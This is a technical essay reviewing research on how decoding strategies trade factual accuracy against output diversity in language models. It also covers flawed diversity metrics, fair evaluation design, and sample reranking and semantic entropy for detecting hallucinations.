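Following the source more closely can also make the writing stiff. In the FaithDial test, context-aware decoding scored lowest for using its own wording, and it sometimes recited the passage without responding to the user. Annotators preferred CoDe to context-aware decoding for creativity 5.5 times as often as the reverse, but preferred CoDe to plain greedy decoding only 1.25 times as often as the reverse.

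## Whether the trade-off survives fair measurement

Factual precision is the share of a model's claims that are true. A model asked for a biography of Joe Biden gets a perfect score if it writes "Biden is a human" ten times. *Core* (2024), which proposes a stricter way to count claims, uses this example to show that a model can raise its score by repeating or paraphrasing the claim most likely to be true, or by making claims too vague to be false.

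In the FactualityPrompts experiment, greedy decoding scored as more factual than top-p sampling but also looped far more often. If it scored higher only because it repeated true sentences, sampling would make text less repetitive without making it less accurate. Counting each true statement only once is one way to check.

### Counting each true sentence once

Massarelli, Petroni and colleagues made this count in *How Decoding Strategies Affect the Verifiability of Generated Text* (2019), three years before FactualityPrompts. They gave a model the title and first sentence of each of the 1,000 most visited Wikipedia pages of 2017. The model had 1.4 billion parameters, was trained on news articles, and wrote 256 tokens per prompt.

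They kept the first five sentences of each text and replaced pronouns with names, so that each sentence made sense by itself. A fact-checking program then searched Wikipedia for evidence and labelled each sentence supported, refuted, or neither. If two sentences in a text had the same label and evidence, only the first counted as unique. In the table, a sentence is "checkable" if the program labelled it supported or refuted.

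| Text | Supported, all sentences (%) | Supported, without repeats (%) | Supported among unique checkable sentences (%) | Distinct four-token sequences, human text = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia itself | 36.6 | 36.6 | 93.0 | 100 |
| Top-p | 13.9 | 11.4 | 68.9 | 61 |
| Top-k | 13.0 | 11.1 | 69.4 | 65 |
| Greedy | 19.6 | 12.1 | 77.2 | 30 |
| Beam search | 25.5 | 11.9 | 81.6 | 27 |
| Delayed beam search | 17.5 | 12.7 | 77.6 | 50 |
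| Beam search, no repeated 20-token sequence | 23.6 | 15.3 | 80.8 | 41 |

Of the sentences beam search generates, 25.5% are supported, compared with 13.9% for top-p sampling. But more than half of beam search's supported sentences are repeats, compared with less than a fifth for top-p. Without repeats, the figures are 11.9% and 11.4%, so five sentences from either method contain about 0.6 different supported statements on average.

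The third measure concerns errors. Among unique checkable sentences, Wikipedia supported 81.6% with beam search and 68.9% with top-p. Repetition can't explain this gap, because the count leaves out repeats for both methods. Combining the two measures gives roughly 3 unique refuted sentences per 100 for beam search and 5 for top-p, so beam search produced fewer false statements, although it didn't produce more true ones.

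The sampling in this test was also very mild. Massarelli and colleagues set k to 2 and p to 0.4, the values that gave each method the most unique supported sentences in trials with a smaller model. They report that higher values made the text less verifiable.

### Search or randomness?

The fact-checking program was unreliable. It classed about 7% of the checkable sentences from Wikipedia itself as refuted by Wikipedia. It correctly identified 46% of the sentences that humans had labelled as supported, but only 6% of those they had labelled as refuted. Nearly half of the sentences it labelled as refuted were not actually refuted.

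Massarelli and colleagues therefore had people check the texts for 200 of the prompts, with five annotations for each.

| Decoding | Repetitions (%) | Supported, without repeats (%) | Supported among unique checkable sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 2 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 41.2 |
| Greedy | 35.6 | 17.6 | 41.8 |
| Beam search | 38.7 | 20.1 | 65.1 |
| Delayed beam search | 25.0 | 23.3 | 50.7 |
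| Beam search, no repeated 20-token sequence | 31.6 | 19.7 | 58.1 |

Beam search leads top-k by 24 points here, twice its lead in the automatic check. But greedy decoding, which also involves no randomness, scores about the same as top-k (41.8% against 41.2%) and produces slightly fewer unique supported sentences. So the advantage of beam search seems to come from comparing many possible texts, as it did in the dialogue experiments with GPT-2 and T5. The annotators didn't check top-p, and top-k was run with a k of 2, which is close to greedy decoding, so these results don't show that top-p with a p of 0.9 would be harmless.

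Some of beam search's accuracy may also come from copying. One sample text in the paper repeats the prompt's sentence about Princess Margaret word for word. The first copy would count as a unique supported sentence, although it adds no new information. A stricter count would leave out anything already in the prompt.

### Delayed beam search

Massarelli and colleagues also proposed a compromise, delayed beam search, which samples the start of each sentence and completes it with beam search. Their best setting samples only the first token, from the 100 most probable, and then uses a beam width of 6. A different first word can make the sentence differ from the one before it, and beam search then finds a probable way to finish it.

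In the automatic check, 12.7% of the method's sentences were unique and supported, slightly more than with ordinary beam search, and Wikipedia supported 77.6% of its unique checkable sentences. It also produced almost twice as many distinct four-token sequences. Human annotators found more unique supported sentences with this method than with any other they checked. But its supported share was 50.7%, 14 points below that of ordinary beam search, so the gain in variety came with a loss of factual accuracy.

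When the random opening was longer, the number of unique supported sentences fell towards the number from top-k sampling. This fits the view that randomness does less harm at the start of a sentence than later on, though a longer opening also means more randomness overall.

Beam search with a ban on repeated 20-token sequences produced the most unique supported sentences according to the automatic check, but came fourth out of five in the human evaluation. The model often repeated a sentence with a word or two changed, which the ban didn't prevent. The automatic check probably counted some of these rewordings as new sentences.

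### Why one setting per method is not enough

Suppose a new method makes errors in 10% of its claims and has a diversity score of 0.5, while top-p sampling with p = 0.9 makes errors in 15% and has a diversity score of 0.7. The new method looks more factual, but lowering p to 0.7 might match both of its figures. In that case, the new method would only be another way to reduce randomness. To rule this out, researchers have to run each method at several settings, plot quality against diversity, and compare the curves at equal diversity.

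Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, express the goal as a formula:

G = Q + λH

Q is the average quality rating that human judges give the texts, and H is the entropy of the distribution over whole texts. The weight λ is small for tasks such as translation, where one good answer is enough, and large for open-ended conversation. Since no single λ suits every task, a comparison should cover the whole curve of Q against H.

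One study compared temperature, top-k and top-p sampling at five settings each, using GPT-2 with 774 million parameters and more than 38,000 paired ratings of 30-token continuations. At the same entropy, the three methods produced text of similar quality, except when entropy was low, where top-p did best and temperature worst.

Nadeem, He and colleagues (2020) reached a similar result in *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation*, using a smaller GPT-2 that they had trained further on news. Crowd workers rated how likely each sentence was to appear in a news article. Top-k, top-p and temperature sampling scored about the same at equal diversity. Combining two of them didn't help. For example, top-k at 500 with a temperature of 0.8 gave results close to those of top-k at 30 alone.

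Nadeem and colleagues then built new samplers to find out what the three methods have in common. One of them, target entropy sampling, adjusts the temperature at every step to keep the entropy constant. This makes the choice of token more random wherever the model is confident, and quality fell drastically. A variant that only lowers the entropy where it is too high performed as well as the standard methods. Ordinary sampling therefore depends heavily on the model's confidence to limit the damage from randomness.

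The two studies show that switching between standard samplers doesn't by itself improve the balance between plausibility and diversity, but neither measured whether the generated text was true. Nadeem and colleagues describe one sample as coherent and informative even though it reports a payment by Steven Spielberg's film studio to "director john nichols", which the model seems to have invented.

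### What later comparisons found

Some later studies did find differences between sampling methods. Zhou, Keuper and Fritz (2024), in *Balancing Diversity and Risk in LLM Sampling*, recorded which words follow 593 sentence openings in Wikipedia. They measured how many suitable tokens each method keeps ("recall") and how many surplus tokens it lets through ("risk"). At a low average risk with Llama 3 8B, top-k had a recall of 0.23 and top-p had 0.15. At high risk, top-p had the higher recall for some models, including Llama 2 70B. The test provides little evidence about names, because Zhou and colleagues excluded sentences that contained proper names.

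They also had GPT-2 XL answer the TruthfulQA questions. Greedy decoding scored 0.338 and sampling without truncation scored 0.421. Sampling made the answers more accurate here, though GPT-2 XL is an old model and the questions invite common misconceptions. With Llama 2 7B on a set of programming problems, greedy decoding did best. The direction of the effect can therefore depend on the questions as well as the model.

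Tuning one method more than another can make it look better than it is. Suppose two methods have the same true accuracy at every setting, and chance shifts each measured score with a standard deviation of about 1 point. If one method is tested at ten settings and the other at only one, the best score for the first will be about 1.5 points above its true accuracy on average, while the score for the second will on average equal its true accuracy.

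Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, found this kind of imbalance in the paper that introduced min-p sampling. One of that paper's tests used about twice as many settings for min-p as for top-p, and ten times as many as for temperature alone. Schaeffer and colleagues ran nine models on school mathematics problems at 31 temperatures, with six cutoff values for each truncation method and three random seeds. When they compared the best scores from equal numbers of settings, min-p was largely indistinguishable from the other methods. With a different prompt format, it was ahead for two models.

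They also re-analysed the original human ratings. Min-p was significantly better in only 1 of 12 comparisons once they corrected for the number of tests. In a second human study, it did better than the other methods mainly at high temperatures, where every method scored worse than it could at lower ones. This may explain why min-p beat top-p in the mathematics tests by Troshin and colleagues, whose score covers many temperatures. In the full plots from those tests, the existing samplers mostly followed the same curve, with no clear winner.

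*p-less Sampling* reports that its own method was more accurate than the others at equal diversity when Llama 2 7B answered a set of science questions. But at temperatures up to 1, all the methods had almost the same diversity, between 0.62 and 0.64, so any difference between them would mostly appear at higher temperatures.

The clearest recent exception to parity is the sampler in *XTC* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026), which changes the order of the candidates. When at least two tokens pass a probability threshold, it removes all of them except the least probable. The paper compares XTC with a higher temperature that produces the same share of distinct word pairs. With Llama 3.3 70B, the higher temperature lowered accuracy on an instruction-following test by 8.8 points, while XTC lowered it by at most 1.7.

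That is a large difference at equal diversity, but it is in instruction following rather than factual accuracy. If the model gives the correct year, 1961, a probability of 0.7 and 1962 a probability of 0.3, XTC at full strength with a threshold of 0.1 removes 1961 and always writes 1962.

### When errors count as diversity

All these comparisons also depend on the diversity measure. The most common one, distinct-n, is the number of different n-word sequences divided by the total number, regardless of their meaning. Zhang and colleagues quote a highly improbable GPT-2 text containing the words "female administratoria llallushoss". That phrase gets a perfect distinct-2 score because no word pair in it repeats.

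Stasaski and Hearst (2022), in *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*, compared measures of diversity on two collections of conversational replies. A model wrote the first collection at different temperatures, and distinct-n had a correlation of 0.89 with temperature. People wrote the second collection, which contained sets of replies with either similar or different content but always in varied words. Distinct-n had a correlation of only 0.34 with the difference in content. A study that raises the temperature and then measures distinct-n will therefore almost certainly find more diversity, even if the content of the replies is no more varied.

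Self-BLEU, the measure of overlap between samples, has the same weakness, since a paraphrase and a false statement both reduce the overlap. Measures based on meaning can ignore paraphrases, but they may still treat errors as variety. The basic version of Stasaski and Hearst's own measure compares every reply with every other in both directions. It adds 1 for a contradiction and 0 for unrelated statements, and subtracts 1 if one reply follows from the other. For five replies about Barack Obama, this gives the following scores:

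| Five replies | Score |
|---|---|
| All five give his birth year as 1961 | −20 |
| Four give 1961, and one says he grew up in Hawaii | −12 |
| Four give 1961, and one gives 1962 | −4 |

The wrong year raises the score twice as much as the true new fact. The measure suits small talk, where one speaker can love a film and another can hate it, but it doesn't suit facts.

Measures that don't look for contradictions can have this problem too. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024) uses the average distance between numerical representations of sentences' meanings, and warns that noisy or irrelevant text also scores high. It recommends checking quality first.

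*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) split 1.7 million responses into claims and grouped those with the same meaning. Its score is the exponential of the entropy of these groups. Four equally common claims give a score of 4, but if one makes up 97% of the total and the others 1% each, the score is only 1.2. This measures content much better than counting word pairs does.

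However, Wright and colleagues did not check whether the claims were true. They found that smaller models produced more diverse claims than larger ones and suggest that larger models memorise more. The score can't distinguish this explanation from the possibility that smaller models make more mistakes, which differ from one another more than correct answers do.

The remedy is to count only valid outputs when measuring diversity. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) divides the number of distinct meanings among valid outputs by the total number of outputs. If six of ten outputs are valid and they make three different points, the score is 0.3, and adding more invalid outputs can't raise it.

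Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, likewise measure how many of the valid answers to a question a model gives. They excluded invalid names, such as Aristotle, whom a small Qwen 2.5 model listed as a well-known woman philosopher. When they kept asking this model for someone new, 71% of its names were invalid. Counting every different name would have made it look very knowledgeable. But in a second test, on mathematical proofs, they told the judging model to classify the approach and ignore whether the proof was correct, so flawed proofs could still add to the measured diversity.

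### Refusals, length and the choice of sentences

A model can also improve its share of true claims by answering fewer questions. Suppose one setting answers 90 of 100 questions and gets 72 right, while another answers 70 and gets 60 right. The second is right in 86% of its answers, compared with 80% for the first, but it gives 12 fewer correct answers. It also makes 10 errors instead of 18, which may matter more to a doctor than to someone writing a quiz. Reporting correct answers, errors and refusals separately lets readers judge which setting suits them.

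Length causes similar problems. Longer texts have more room for errors and tend to have lower distinct-n scores because common phrases recur. Fixing the length, as the studies above did for GPT-2, removes this difference but forces a model to continue past the point where it would have stopped. Without a limit, the endless replies that some models produce at temperature 0 would dominate any average. A test should therefore let models stop by themselves, set a high maximum length, and report how often replies reach it.

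Checking only some of the sentences can hide errors or exaggerate them. Massarelli and colleagues checked only the first five sentences, so they would have missed errors that build up later in a text. They treated sentences of more than 50 tokens as uncheckable, and uncut sampling tends to produce longer sentences than greedy decoding. Their main test used popular subjects, and they found fewer supported sentences when they tried random Wikipedia pages. A model has probably half-learned more of the facts about obscure subjects, and sampling reduces accuracy most on half-learned facts.

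### Designing a fair test

A fair test would use the same prompts and one model with downloadable weights, ideally in both its base and instruction-tuned versions. The prompts should cover well-known and obscure subjects and ask for several paragraphs. The test should sample at perhaps six settings, from mild to strong randomness. It also needs both greedy decoding and beam search, to separate the effect of search from that of randomness.

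Each sampling setting needs several runs per prompt, such as ten. To compare methods at their best settings, researchers should try the same number of settings for each method, choose the best on one set of prompts, and report its results on another.

People or a program would then split every reply into claims, drop those that only restate the prompt, and check the rest. For each setting, the researchers would report:

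- the number of different correct claims in a single reply
- the share of checked claims that are false
- the number of different correct claims across all ten replies
- the share of claims that the checker couldn't decide, along with refusals and replies that reached the maximum length

It matters where repeats are removed. Suppose ten replies to one prompt contain 100 claims in total:

| | Greedy | Sampling |
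|---|---|---|
| Correct claims | 90 | 80 |
| Different correct claims | 9 | 30 |
| Different false claims | 1 | 18 |
| Error rate, counting every claim (%) | 10 | 20 |
| Error rate after merging repeats across replies (%) | 10 | 38 |

Correct claims recur across replies, while errors tend to differ, so merging repeated claims across replies makes sampling's error rate look almost twice as high. A user who reads one reply would see an error rate of 20%. The error rate should therefore be measured on single replies, with repeats removed only within each reply, and diversity should be measured from the correct claims in all ten replies combined.

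Researchers should test an automatic checker against human labels on a sample of claims from every decoding method, because a checker that misses more errors in repetitive text than in varied text would distort the comparison. Another simple check, described in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024), is to insert an empty phrase such as "the document discusses" and see whether the score changes.

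Detecting a smaller effect requires checking more claims. With an error rate of about 25%, reliably detecting a difference of 5 percentage points takes roughly 1,200 independent claims per setting, while detecting a difference of 1 point takes about 29,000. Errors in the same reply often depend on one another, so the real numbers would be higher. Many of the tests that used a few hundred texts could not have detected the small effects that now seem typical of instruction-tuned models.

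Plotting the error rate against the number of different correct claims across replies would give a curve for each method. If more randomness raises both, the trade-off is real for that model, and the slope is the increase in error rate per additional correct claim. If it raises only the error rate, the apparent diversity consists of rewording and mistakes.

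## Whether variety requires random word choice

Variety doesn't always require random word choice. Someone who wants ten café names can ask a chatbot for one name ten times and rely on sampling to make the answers differ. Asking once for a list of ten can also work, even with greedy decoding, because the names already on the list affect which name comes next.

A program can also keep the randomness but sample several answers and choose one to show the user. A random error then reaches the user only if the chosen answer contains it.

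### Asking for many answers at once

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) measured what share of the possible answers to simple questions a model gives in one long list. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters covered 48% with up to 10 answers, 67% with up to 20, and 89% with up to 50. GPT-4o's results were within about a percentage point. Verbalized sampling, a prompt that also asks for a probability for each answer, did about as well with Llama but slightly worse with GPT-4o, covering 84% instead of 90% with up to 50 answers.

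Coverage doesn't account for false answers, though. When Ivgi and colleagues asked models for 25 answers to questions with fewer correct ones, the models invented many of the rest, even with greedy decoding. Asking for a long list can therefore cause errors even without random sampling.

### Varying the plan

A model can vary longer texts by starting each from a different plan. In *Where You Inject Diversity Matters*, Zhang, Xin and Zhong (2026) had a model write 20 short outlines for the same request in a single reply. Each outline listed four to six keywords for aspects such as tone, perspective and focus, and no two outlines were supposed to share more than one keyword. The model then wrote one text from each outline. In a second version, the model listed four dimensions with eight options each, and a program combined the options so that the plans differed as much as possible.

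They compared these methods with raising the temperature and with a "random string" method, in which the model first writes a meaningless string and then uses it as a seed for its answer. GPT-5.3-Chat rated the difference between each pair of texts and the quality of each text on a scale from 1 to 10. The results below are for DeepSeek-V3.2, which wrote 20 short stories for each of 100 prompts.

| Method | Distinct three-word sequences (%) | Judged diversity | Judged quality |
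|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 (default) | 93 | 5.3 | 8.2 |
| Temperature 1.5 | 98 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| Random string | 87 | 3.7 | 8.0 |
| Combined options | 93 | 6.9 | 8.4 |
| Varied outlines | 91 | 8.1 | 8.2 |

Temperature 1.5 gave the most varied wording, but the judge didn't rate the stories as any more different from one another. The diversity score fell from 5.3 to 4.7, though this may be partly chance because scores varied a lot between prompts. Varied outlines raised diversity to 8.1 at about the same quality.

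The judge may overrate the outlines because they explicitly vary tone and format, which are easy to detect. A different measure, the average distance between numerical representations of the stories' meanings, rose only from 0.34 to 0.38.

A higher temperature also increased variety in some other tests. With Qwen3-4B, it raised the judged diversity of stories slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2, though outlines reached 6.5. On NoveltyBench, a set of prompts with many acceptable answers, DeepSeek gave 19.3 distinct answers out of 20 at temperature 1.5, compared with 18.0 with outlines and 17.9 at the default. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) warns that raw diversity is misleading when many outputs are poor, and incoherent answers may have raised DeepSeek's count at temperature 1.5.

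### How much of the plan reaches the text

A varied plan is useless if the model ignores it. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues defined a transmission score:

T = I(Y; Z) / H(Z)

Z is the plan or random string, and Y is the finished text. H(Z) is the entropy of the plans, and I(Y; Z) is the part of the variation in the texts that comes from the plans. A score of 0 means the plan has no effect on the text, and a score of 1 means a reader could fully recover the plan from the text.

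With Qwen3-4B on everyday chat requests, varied outlines scored 0.55, combined options 0.46 and random strings 0.003. Random strings differ greatly from one another but contain no information about what to write.

The same calculation splits the variety of the texts into two parts. With varied outlines, the texts had an entropy of 2.98 bits per token, of which 1.74 came from the outlines and 1.24 from random word choice. The calculation probably overestimates the contribution of the outlines somewhat, because it used only ten outlines per prompt to estimate how probable each text was overall.

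These texts were still sampled at the default temperature of 1. In principle, a program could write both the outlines and the texts with greedy decoding and still get 20 different stories. The experiment doesn't show how varied or good those stories would be.

### Random words and invented reviewers

Adding unrelated words to the prompt is a simpler method. Agrawal and Goyal (2026), in *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts*, asked four models 100 questions such as "Name 10 Hollywood actors". They asked each question 100 times at a temperature of 0.9, with or without a random word at the start. A model that always gave the same list would produce 10 different names in total.

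A random word raised the median number of different answers from 18 to 35 for the small model Gemma 3 4B, but only from 16 to 18 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The increases were statistically significant for all four models, but Agrawal and Goyal describe the effect as relatively small.

Even Gemma's gain is smaller than it looks. The entropy of its answers rose from 3.85 to 4.16 bits, equivalent to going from about 14 equally common answers to about 18, so most of the additional answers were rare.

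Some of them may also have been wrong. One question asks for the 10 largest African countries by area, which has only one correct set. Any eleventh name would be an error, but it would raise both the count and the entropy.

Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, tested how temperature and prompts affect the variety of book reviews. They had models review 742 books, up to ten times each, and compared the results with human reviews. At a temperature of 1.2, Llama 2 13B Chat wrote only positive reviews for 82% of the books. Asking the model to write as a particular person lowered this to 58%. The human reviews were all positive for 3% of the books.

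Much of the variety seems to have disappeared in training. For 6% of the books, the base version of Llama 2, which had no training on human preferences, wrote only positive reviews. A higher temperature can't easily restore opinions that further training has made very unlikely.

Raising the temperature can, however, ruin the text. Wu and colleagues counted a review as valid if its perplexity was at most 20, a limit that excludes garbled text. At a temperature of 1.0, practically all of Llama 2 13B Chat's reviews were valid. At 1.5, with no tokens excluded from sampling, only 51% were valid, or 39% when the prompt named a person to imitate. With top-p set to 0.9, which excludes the least likely tokens, the share stayed at about 99% even at 1.5, so nearly all of the damage came from very unlikely tokens.

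### Nobody checked the facts

None of these three studies measured factuality. Zhang and colleagues rated coherence, relevance and overall quality. Agrawal and Goyal saw no decline in their outputs but left the effect on accuracy to future work. Wu and colleagues ran generated programs to see whether they worked, but didn't check whether the book reviews described the books correctly, so a fluent review of an invented plot would count as valid.

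*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) measured precision and diversity on open-ended questions and reported that both were high. But the additional diversity came from restoring some of the model's layers, so the result doesn't show what a prompt alone can do.

Varying the outline may cause fewer errors than raising the temperature. Suppose ten outlines for a biography of Barack Obama each focus on a different part of his life, such as his childhood, legal career or presidency. The biographies can then differ in content even if greedy decoding gives 1961 as his birth year in all of them.

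But an outline can also lead the model towards subjects it knows less about, where its most probable answer is more often wrong. It is still unclear which effect is larger. Researchers could find out by checking the claims in texts written with greedy decoding from varied outlines.

### Correct facts first, wrong ones later

There is more direct evidence on how selecting among several samples affects factuality. In *Know When To Stop*, Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024) studied semantic drift, in which a text becomes less relevant, coherent or true as it goes on. They had the base model Llama 2 70B write 500 biographies at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9. A program split each biography into facts and checked them against Wikipedia.

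Their drift score measures how cleanly the correct facts in a text come before the wrong ones. For each possible split of the text, it averages the share of facts before the split that are correct and the share of facts after it that are wrong. The score is the highest of these averages. Suppose a text has ten facts, and only the first four and the sixth are correct. Splitting after the fourth gives shares of 1 and 5/6, so the score is 0.92.

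The average score was 0.78. Because the score uses the best split, even randomly ordered facts would usually score above 0.5, so Spataru and colleagues also compared the texts with shuffled versions. The drift was statistically significant in more than 40% of the biographies. It often started early: in 37% of the texts, the best split fell within the first tenth of the facts.

Randomness doesn't seem to cause drift, because Spataru and colleagues found nearly the same drift scores with greedy decoding, which also produced more repetitive text. These scores measure the order of correct and wrong facts, so they don't show which method made fewer errors. A simple explanation for drift is that the model first produces the facts it learned best and then runs out.

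### Drawing five sentences and keeping one

If a model runs out of correct facts, it helps to stop early, but this also removes correct facts. Spataru and colleagues therefore tried a second remedy, called resample-then-rerank, which works as follows:

1. The model samples three additional biographies of the same person.
2. It samples five candidates for the next sentence of the main text.
3. For each candidate, the program finds the most similar sentence in each additional biography and averages the similarities.
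4. The program keeps the candidate with the highest average, excluding sentences that are already in the text.

The idea is that a fact the model has learned should recur across samples, while an invented one should vary. The two right-hand columns below show the number of facts multiplied by the share that was correct or wrong.

| Method | Facts per biography | Correct (%) | Correct facts | Wrong facts |
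|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 43.9 | 44.6 | 19.6 | 24.3 |
| Stopping when an end marker is among the top 5 tokens | 14.5 | 58.0 | 8.4 | 6.1 |
| Reranking | 40.2 | 53.3 | 21.4 | 18.8 |
| Reranking, and stopping when agreement falls | 17.1 | 67.2 | 11.5 | 5.6 |

Reranking raised the share of correct facts from 44.6% to 53.3%. It also produced slightly more correct facts per biography, so the model didn't just write less. Early stopping removed far more errors, but it also removed more than half of the correct facts.

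Reranking required roughly 40 times as much computation as ordinary sampling, and almost half of the remaining facts were still wrong. The comparison also doesn't include greedy decoding, so it shows that selecting among samples is better than accepting the first one, but not that it is better than avoiding randomness altogether.

Letting the model look up facts worked less well in this test. With one call to a question-answering system, 43.9% of facts were correct, about the same as without the system. The model often sent the system unnecessary questions and couldn't handle wrong answers.

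### Ranking replies by certainty

Choosing among sampled replies can also make a model more faithful to its context. In *Sequence-Level Certainty Reduces Hallucination in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2023) sampled several complete replies to a message and kept the one with the highest certainty. They measured certainty either as the average log-probability of the reply's tokens or as agreement, which is the sum of how strongly the reply and each other candidate support one another, as scored by an entailment model.

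The table shows the share of replies that a classifier labeled faithful on FaithDial, a set of conversations with unsupported content removed. The sampling combined top-p with top-k.

| Model | Beam search (%) | One sample (%) | Most probable sample (%) | Sample with most agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 66.0 | 91.2 | 97.6 | 95.7 |
| GPT-2 medium | 71.6 | 93.8 | 98.2 | 96.8 |
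| T5-base | 99.3 | 87.7 | 95.3 | 89.1 |
| OpenLlama 3B | 68.3 | 95.7 | 98.6 | 97.2 |

Ranking reduced the share of unfaithful replies in every row of the table. For GPT-2 small, choosing the most probable of five replies cut the share from 8.8% to 2.4%, and choosing from 20 lowered it to 1.3%.

For three models, beam search was much less faithful than a single random sample. *PICK* and the summarisation tests would suggest the opposite, and the reason for the discrepancy is unclear. For T5-base, however, beam search reached 99.3%, better than either kind of ranking, so drawing several samples isn't always the best way to get a faithful reply.

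The gains also depended on the dataset. On CMU-DoG, the conversations about films, probability ranking raised GPT-2 small's share of faithful replies from 38% to 50%. On a third dataset, TopicalChat, it lowered T5-base's share from 26% to 24%.

Part of the improvement may come from copying, because copied replies tend to have a high average probability and the classifier would presumably accept them as faithful. The results give only the share of faithful replies, so they don't show whether the selected replies were also good answers.

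### Using disagreement to detect errors

The same comparison between samples can warn a user about an answer instead of replacing it. A common measure is semantic entropy. A program samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and computes the entropy of the groups:

SE = −Σ p(C) log p(C)

Here p(C) is the share of answers in group C. If ten answers about Obama's birth year split into six for 1961, three for 1962 and one for 1960, the semantic entropy is 0.90, using natural logarithms. If all ten agree, it is zero.

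Unlike token entropy, semantic entropy doesn't rise when samples differ only in their choice of synonyms. Spataru and colleagues found a similar advantage in comparing samples. Across 4,516 sentences, measures based on token probabilities had little correlation with accuracy, while the best measure of disagreement between samples had a correlation of −0.41.

Disagreement among samples can't reveal an error they all share. *From Tokens to Semantics* used ten sampled answers per question for most of its tests, with models that included GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. All the samples fell into one group, giving a semantic entropy of zero, for 39% of the questions with a hallucinated answer in AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, and for 99% of those in a set of financial summaries.

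The 99% probably overstates how often the samples agreed. The program grouped answers by the similarity of their numerical representations, and two long summaries that differ in one figure would have almost identical representations. But a detector that misses a changed figure is still of little use for financial summaries.

More randomness makes the samples disagree more often but doesn't reliably improve detection. The table gives the average AUROC of classifiers that combined disagreement with token probabilities, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

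| Dataset | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | 0.700 | 0.461 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 0.634 | 0.706 |

Each dataset had only about 200 questions, so the improvement on HotpotQA could be chance. The fall on AmbigQA is harder to dismiss. Its questions often have several correct answers, so different answers aren't necessarily a sign of error. For example, a criminal jury can have 6, 7, 12 or 15 members depending on the place.

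Token probabilities can help detect hallucinations when all the samples agree. In those cases, they showed more uncertainty for hallucinated answers than for correct ones on six of seven datasets. But depending on the dataset, between 21% and 56% of the hallucinated answers still looked more certain than a typical correct one. Neither agreement between samples nor token probabilities will reveal a false statement that a model repeats confidently.

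### When the selected answer is better

Randomness can make a single answer worse and still improve the answer selected from several. Suppose a model answers 1961 with a probability of 0.6, split equally among three wordings, and 1962 with a probability of 0.4, always in the same words. If each wording starts with a different token, greedy decoding picks 1962, because its one wording has a probability of 0.4 and each wording of 1961 has only 0.2. Sampling several answers and taking a majority vote by meaning usually picks 1961.

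| Correct year | Greedy right (%) | One sample right (%) | Vote of 5 right (%) | Vote of 25 right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 0 | 60 | 68 | 85 |
| 1962 | 100 | 40 | 32 | 15 |

In the first row, voting does better than both a single sample and greedy decoding. In the second, the model puts most of its probability on the wrong year, so additional samples make the outcome worse. Voting therefore helps only if the correct meaning is more common among the samples than any wrong one. If the model had only one wording for each year, voting would tend towards the same answer as greedy decoding but use much more compute.

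A selector that can check answers against something outside the model, such as by testing computer code or looking facts up in a reliable source, needs only one correct sample. If each sample is right 30% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of five is right is 83%. The samples must differ enough for this to work, because five identical answers are no more likely to include a correct one than a single answer is.

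Selecting among samples cannot recover an answer that the model never produces. If the model gives a common misconception a probability of 0.99, five samples will all repeat it about 95% of the time. Their agreement would then make the false answer look more trustworthy. Greedy decoding would give the same false answer.

Selection also removes some of the variety that sampling provides, since the most typical of five replies varies less from one request to the next than a random one does. A developer who wants both accuracy and variety could sample several texts from each of several outlines and keep the best text for each outline. The different outlines would make the texts vary, and selection would remove some of the random errors within them.
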